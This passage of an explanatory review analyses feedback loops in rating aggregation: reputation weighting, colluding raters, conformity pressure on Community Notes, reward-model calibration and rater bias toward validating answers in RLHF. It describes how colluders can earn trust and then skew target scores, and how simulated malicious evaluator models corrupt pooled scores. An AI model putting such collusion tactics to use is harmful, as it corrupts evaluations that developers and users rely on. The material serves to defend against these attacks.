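*Decoding Information from noisy, redundant, and intentionally-distorted sources* warns of multiple local minima in problems of this kind. Its method starts with equal weights, then weights each contributor by one over their estimated standard deviation and gradually shifts to one over the variance. This wouldn't help in the ten-rating example. Five ratings lie on each side of 75, so weighting each rating by one over its distance from the estimate leaves the estimate at 75, and the later shift to one over the squared distance pulls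 it to 74.

Each contributor's ratings are part of the average used to judge them, which causes another error that averaging over many items doesn't remove. Suppose six people are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 100, and one of them holds half the weight while the others hold 10% each. That person's mean squared distance from the weighted average is 30, and everyone else's is 110. Holding a lot of weight makes a person look accurate, which then justifies the weight. *Information filtering via Iterative Refinement* derives a formula for this bias and subtracts it from each contributor's estimated variance. Comparing each person with the weighted average of the other five nearly removes the difference, giving 120 for the person with half the weight and 136 for the others.

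### When iterative filtering converges

De Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, use a gentler formula. Each contributor's weight is a constant *c* minus the contributor's mean squared distance from the pooled scores. They prove that the procedure converges to a single answer if *c* is large enough that no weight goes negative. A very large *c* gives everyone nearly equal weight, so the result approaches the plain average.

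Even when the rule has only one possible answer, that answer can still be inaccurate. For the ten ratings above, the rule gives 76.2 with *c* = 1,600 and 79.8 with *c* = 900, both further from the honest mean than the plain average of 75. The colluders are the largest group in complete agreement, so they gain weight as the average moves towards them, and a smaller, stricter *c* makes this worse.

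The method did better in tests with real film ratings and simulated attackers. De Kerchove and Van Dooren took 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, on a scale from 1 to 5, and added 237 false raters, a fifth of the total. When the false raters gave random scores, film scores moved by an average of 0.11 points with iterative filtering and 0.15 with a plain mean. When they gave 5 to a favourite film and 1 to every other film they rated, the changes were 0.16 with filtering and 0.38 with the mean. These attackers' ratings stood out on nearly every film. De Kerchove and Van Dooren acknowledge that cleverer attackers could rate most films honestly to earn trust, then give false scores to a few targets.

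They argue that such attackers would need to outnumber a target film's honest raters to change its score significantly. That seems too optimistic for a weighted average. If 20 honest people rate a film 3 and 10 equally trusted colluders rate it 5, the score rises to 3.67.

In *Rating through Voting*, Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic (2012) treat each possible rating as a candidate in an election. A candidate gains credibility from the trust of the contributors who chose it, and contributors gain trust from the credibility of their choices. Each vote is weighted by the contributor's trust raised to a power α. In the paper's tests, powers below 1.5 gave too little protection against collusion, and Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic chose α = 2. They also warn that large powers marginalize honest contributors who agree less often with the community.

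Even α = 2 can drive a dissenting minority's weight toward zero. Suppose 70 people choose one rating and 30 choose another, and the same two groups form on every question. The minority's share of the weight falls from 30% to 7% after one repetition and to 0.3% after two. If everyone agrees on seven questions out of ten and the groups split only on the other three, the minority keeps about 21% of the weight. A dissenting group's influence therefore depends on how many uncontroversial questions the developer happens to include.

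### Trust weights that all reached the cap

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, tested a reputation loop on scores of AI answers. The setting is a network where independent computers run language models and earn rewards based on the pooled score of their answers. Five small models, rather than people, scored the answers by comparing each with a reference text, and the attacks were simulated.

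After each answer, the system updates evaluator *e*'s trust weight:

$$w_e \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(w_e\,(1+\lambda(0.5-d_e)),\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max}\big)$$

Here *dₑ* is the distance between the evaluator's score and the pooled score as a fraction of the 10-point scale, and λ sets how fast the weights change. An evaluator within 5 points of the pooled score gains weight. In the runs without attacks, all five evaluators met this lenient standard on average, with mean distances between 0.09 and 0.21.

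One of the five evaluators should not have gained any trust. Its scores correlated at −0.49 with the researchers' ground-truth measure of answer quality, so it tended to score worse answers higher. Its average distance from the pooled score, 0.21, was the largest of the five but still well inside the limit. With λ = 0.1 and a cap of twice the starting weight (invented values), this evaluator would reach the cap after about 25 typical updates, and the best evaluators would reach it after about 18. Each evaluator scored roughly 3,000 answers per run.

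Tian and colleagues report that weights can drift up to the cap in this way, which makes the adaptive weighted average little different from a plain one. Their results fit this explanation. With four fifths of the evaluators malicious, random noise lowered the average reward by 1.1% under both rules, and deliberately low scores lowered it by 52.1% under the plain average and 52.2% under the adaptive one. Tian and colleagues also blame the loop itself, because the system judges evaluators against a result that those evaluators help to set.

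The median did no better against coordinated attacks at that level, with a change of −57.2% under low scores, as expected when most evaluators are corrupt. With the usual three evaluators per answer, the trimmed mean equals the median. Without attacks, the median of all five evaluators correlated at 0.75 with the quality measure, compared with 0.58 for the mean. In this experiment, a robust average that used no rating history was therefore more useful than the reputation system.

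### Contributors who learn to agree

People can also respond to a reputation system by changing what they report. The closest evidence from human raters comes from Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write explanatory notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. From September 2022, contributors gained points when their ratings matched a note's final status and lost points when they didn't, and newcomers had to earn enough points before they could write notes.

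*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared behaviour before and after the change. The platform's scoring model places each contributor and each note on a scale that roughly reflects ideology. The share of contributors on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the match between a contributor's position and a note's became less predictive of the rating, with the correlation falling from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial subjects also received fewer notes relative to other subjects.

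Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that minority contributors adapted to the majority to protect their standing. The timing supports this, but the study has no comparable group that was exempt from the new rule, and the platform changed owner at the end of October 2022. A weaker link between ideology and ratings could also mean that people had started to judge notes more fairly. Contributors who joined before the new rule shifted differently from those who joined afterwards, which is some evidence that experience of the rule mattered.

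In the researchers' behavioural model, contributors weigh their real opinion against a penalty for missing the expected consensus. In a simple version, each person reports the midpoint between their opinion and that consensus. In the religious custom example, 70 people would honestly give 80 and 30 would give 20. If everyone expects a consensus of 62, the honest mean, the reports become 71 and 41. Their mean is still 62, but the gap between the groups has halved, so the developer would think opinion much less divided than it is. If the system publishes medians, everyone expects 80, and the minority reports 50. The mean report rises from 62 to 71, and no outlier filter or trust weight could recover the original ratings.

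Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging contributors by their consistency instead of their agreement with others. Their method models each note's quality, each contributor's general leniency and the ideological match between contributor and note, then gives more weight to contributors whose ratings stay close to the model's predictions for them. Someone who always disagrees with the majority in the same way therefore keeps their influence. In the Community Notes data, the method predicted unseen ratings better than the platform's algorithm did. It removes much of the pressure to conform, but predicting ratings well doesn't show that it identifies helpful notes. Like checks that use repeated items, it also can't expose a colluder who rates consistently.

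Companies that drop paid raters with low agreement scores create much the same incentive. Community Notes is only an indirect guide to how those raters respond, because its raters are unpaid volunteers who earn the right to write notes, and they judge notes about public controversies rather than AI answers.

### Calibration through the model

PEBS, which fits a slope and an offset for each contributor, uses a reward model in place of the consensus. Raj trained the model on comparisons by 1,113 PRISM participants, then calibrated 1,394 participants from the same dataset against its scores. Up to four fifths of the calibrated participants had therefore also supplied training data. Because their tastes shaped the model, these participants will tend to match its scores better than equally careful participants outside the training set.

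PEBS makes only one pass and leaves the reward model unchanged. A feedback loop forms if a developer uses the calibrated ratings to train the next reward model and then calibrates everyone again. In the test closest to this kind of reuse, Raj fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, Skywork. Training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved a certain distance from its starting point, while training on the PEBS-adjusted reward did not. This suggests that calibration can affect later training, but the test did not include a second round of human ratings.

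The developer can prevent contributors from influencing the reward model they are calibrated against by splitting them into, say, five groups and training five reward models, each on four of the groups. The developer then calibrates each group against the model trained without its data. This takes five training runs instead of one. A check that needs less compute would compare calibration errors for the 278 people Raj held out of reward-model training with those for the 1,113 he included.

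Training the model could also change how contributors rate, because they see different answers after each round. Participants in *PRISM-X* rewarded wordier and more sycophantic answers, but the study did not test whether reading such answers made people like them more.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that stressful working conditions or distressing material may gradually shift raters towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction *f* of judgements come from people in such a state, and the state raises the chance of preferring a validating answer by δ, the pooled preference for that answer rises by *f*δ. With *f* = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favour of the validating answer. Adding raters doesn't remove the shift, because it goes in the same direction for everyone affected.

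They then follow the shift through training. Moving from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the validating answer's lead in the Bradley–Terry model. In the ideal result of reinforcement learning, the odds that the language model gives this answer instead of the alternative grow by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\lambda}\right)$$

where Δ*r* is the change in the lead and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 3.3, so a shift of three percentage points in the ratings can more than triple the odds in the model's answers.

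Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit, and their numbers are illustrative. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. They say that direct evidence about preference raters is limited, and they make no claim about how any particular model was trained. They suggest looking for drift within work sessions and after a run of distressing prompts, while controlling for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Testing their most direct prediction, that a preference for validation grows with total exposure, requires records that only the companies hold.

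Their argument covers how raters affect the model, but a full loop also requires the model's new answers to change the raters. Suppose working conditions add 3 percentage points to the preference for validation in every round, and half of the previous round's total shift carries over because contributors have got used to such answers. The total shift would settle at 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6 points. If all of it carried over, the total would keep growing by 3 points a round. How serious the loop is therefore depends on the carry-over rate, which none of these studies measures.

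### Breaking the loops

With *frozen statistics*, the developer computes the centre and spread from a carefully checked batch and doesn't update them from filtered data. This stops the spread from shrinking and the centre from drifting, but the filter becomes outdated when honest ratings change. If better models raise the honest mean by one standard deviation, a frozen 2-deviation filter rejects 16% of honest ratings instead of 5%, and nearly all of the extra rejected ratings come from people who noticed the improvement. The developer therefore needs to plan a date for a fresh batch.

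*Leave-one-out estimates* compare each contributor's ratings with a result computed without them. This stops contributors from endorsing themselves, but each of the four colluders who report 90 still gets support from the other three. Contributors are also still under pressure to conform. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) describes one rule that penalises participants for distance from the others' average, and another that rewards them for how much their report improves the pooled prediction. The second rule doesn't reward conformity for its own sake, but it requires known outcomes. Wang tested it on classifiers for network intrusions and card fraud, where the right answer eventually becomes known. Preferences have no such outcome unless the developer substitutes ratings from people it trusts.

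*Fixed anchor items* are answers that stay the same from round to round. They help with drifting centres, reputation and calibration through the model, because any change in an anchor's pooled score must come from the contributors or the method. Suppose 81 trusted ratings of the anchors average 60, with a standard deviation of 15 and a standard error of 1.7. If the filter's running centre for the same answers is 63.3, the gap is about two standard errors. A pool with ten per cent colluders could drift that far with *r* = 30. Tian and colleagues also suggest occasional anchor tasks for updating trust. Colluders who recognise the anchors can rate them honestly and cheat elsewhere, so the developer has to make anchors look like ordinary items and replace them now and then.

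*Capped weights* prevent one contributor from taking over, but they don't stop a group. If the developer in the example that locked onto 74 limits each contributor to 20% of the total weight, the estimate rises from 74 to about 87, because four colluders can together hold 80%. Tian and colleagues' experiments had the opposite problem, because everyone reached the cap and the reputation system became a plain average. A cap reduces the damage only if it is tight relative to the likely size of a colluding group.

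A *separate audit sample* doesn't break any of the four loops, but it can reveal all of them if the developer never uses it for updating. For the filters, 200 ratings from trusted people are enough to detect the shrinking spread in the first example. A 2-deviation filter should reject about 9 of them, but it would reject about 29 after the spread has settled at 0.73. For reputation weights, the developer can compare the weighted result with the trusted ratings on the same items. Detecting a change in contributors' tastes is harder, because people who rate for the audit every month also see the model's new answers. The developer would need some raters who have not worked with the model before.

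*Stored versions* let the developer undo a loop after discovering it. A rollback needs the old centre, spread, trust weights and reward model, as well as the original reports with contributor identifiers, including those the filter rejected. Without the rejected reports, the developer can restore the January threshold but can't recompute what February's scores should have been. If rollback is automatic, a few people could keep a rating platform's scales permanently out of date by flooding it with junk data to cause false alarms. Kloft and Laskov mention such flooding attacks but don't analyse them.

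A developer could measure these loops directly in human preference data by randomly dividing contributors into two groups that judge the same answers. The developer would update the thresholds and weights after every round for one group and freeze them for the other. After several rounds, trusted raters from outside both groups would score a common sample. Comparing each group's pooled scores with the trusted raters' scores would show how much error the reuse adds. To test whether the model changes how its raters judge, the developer would also have to train a separate model on each group's data and show each group only its own model's answers.
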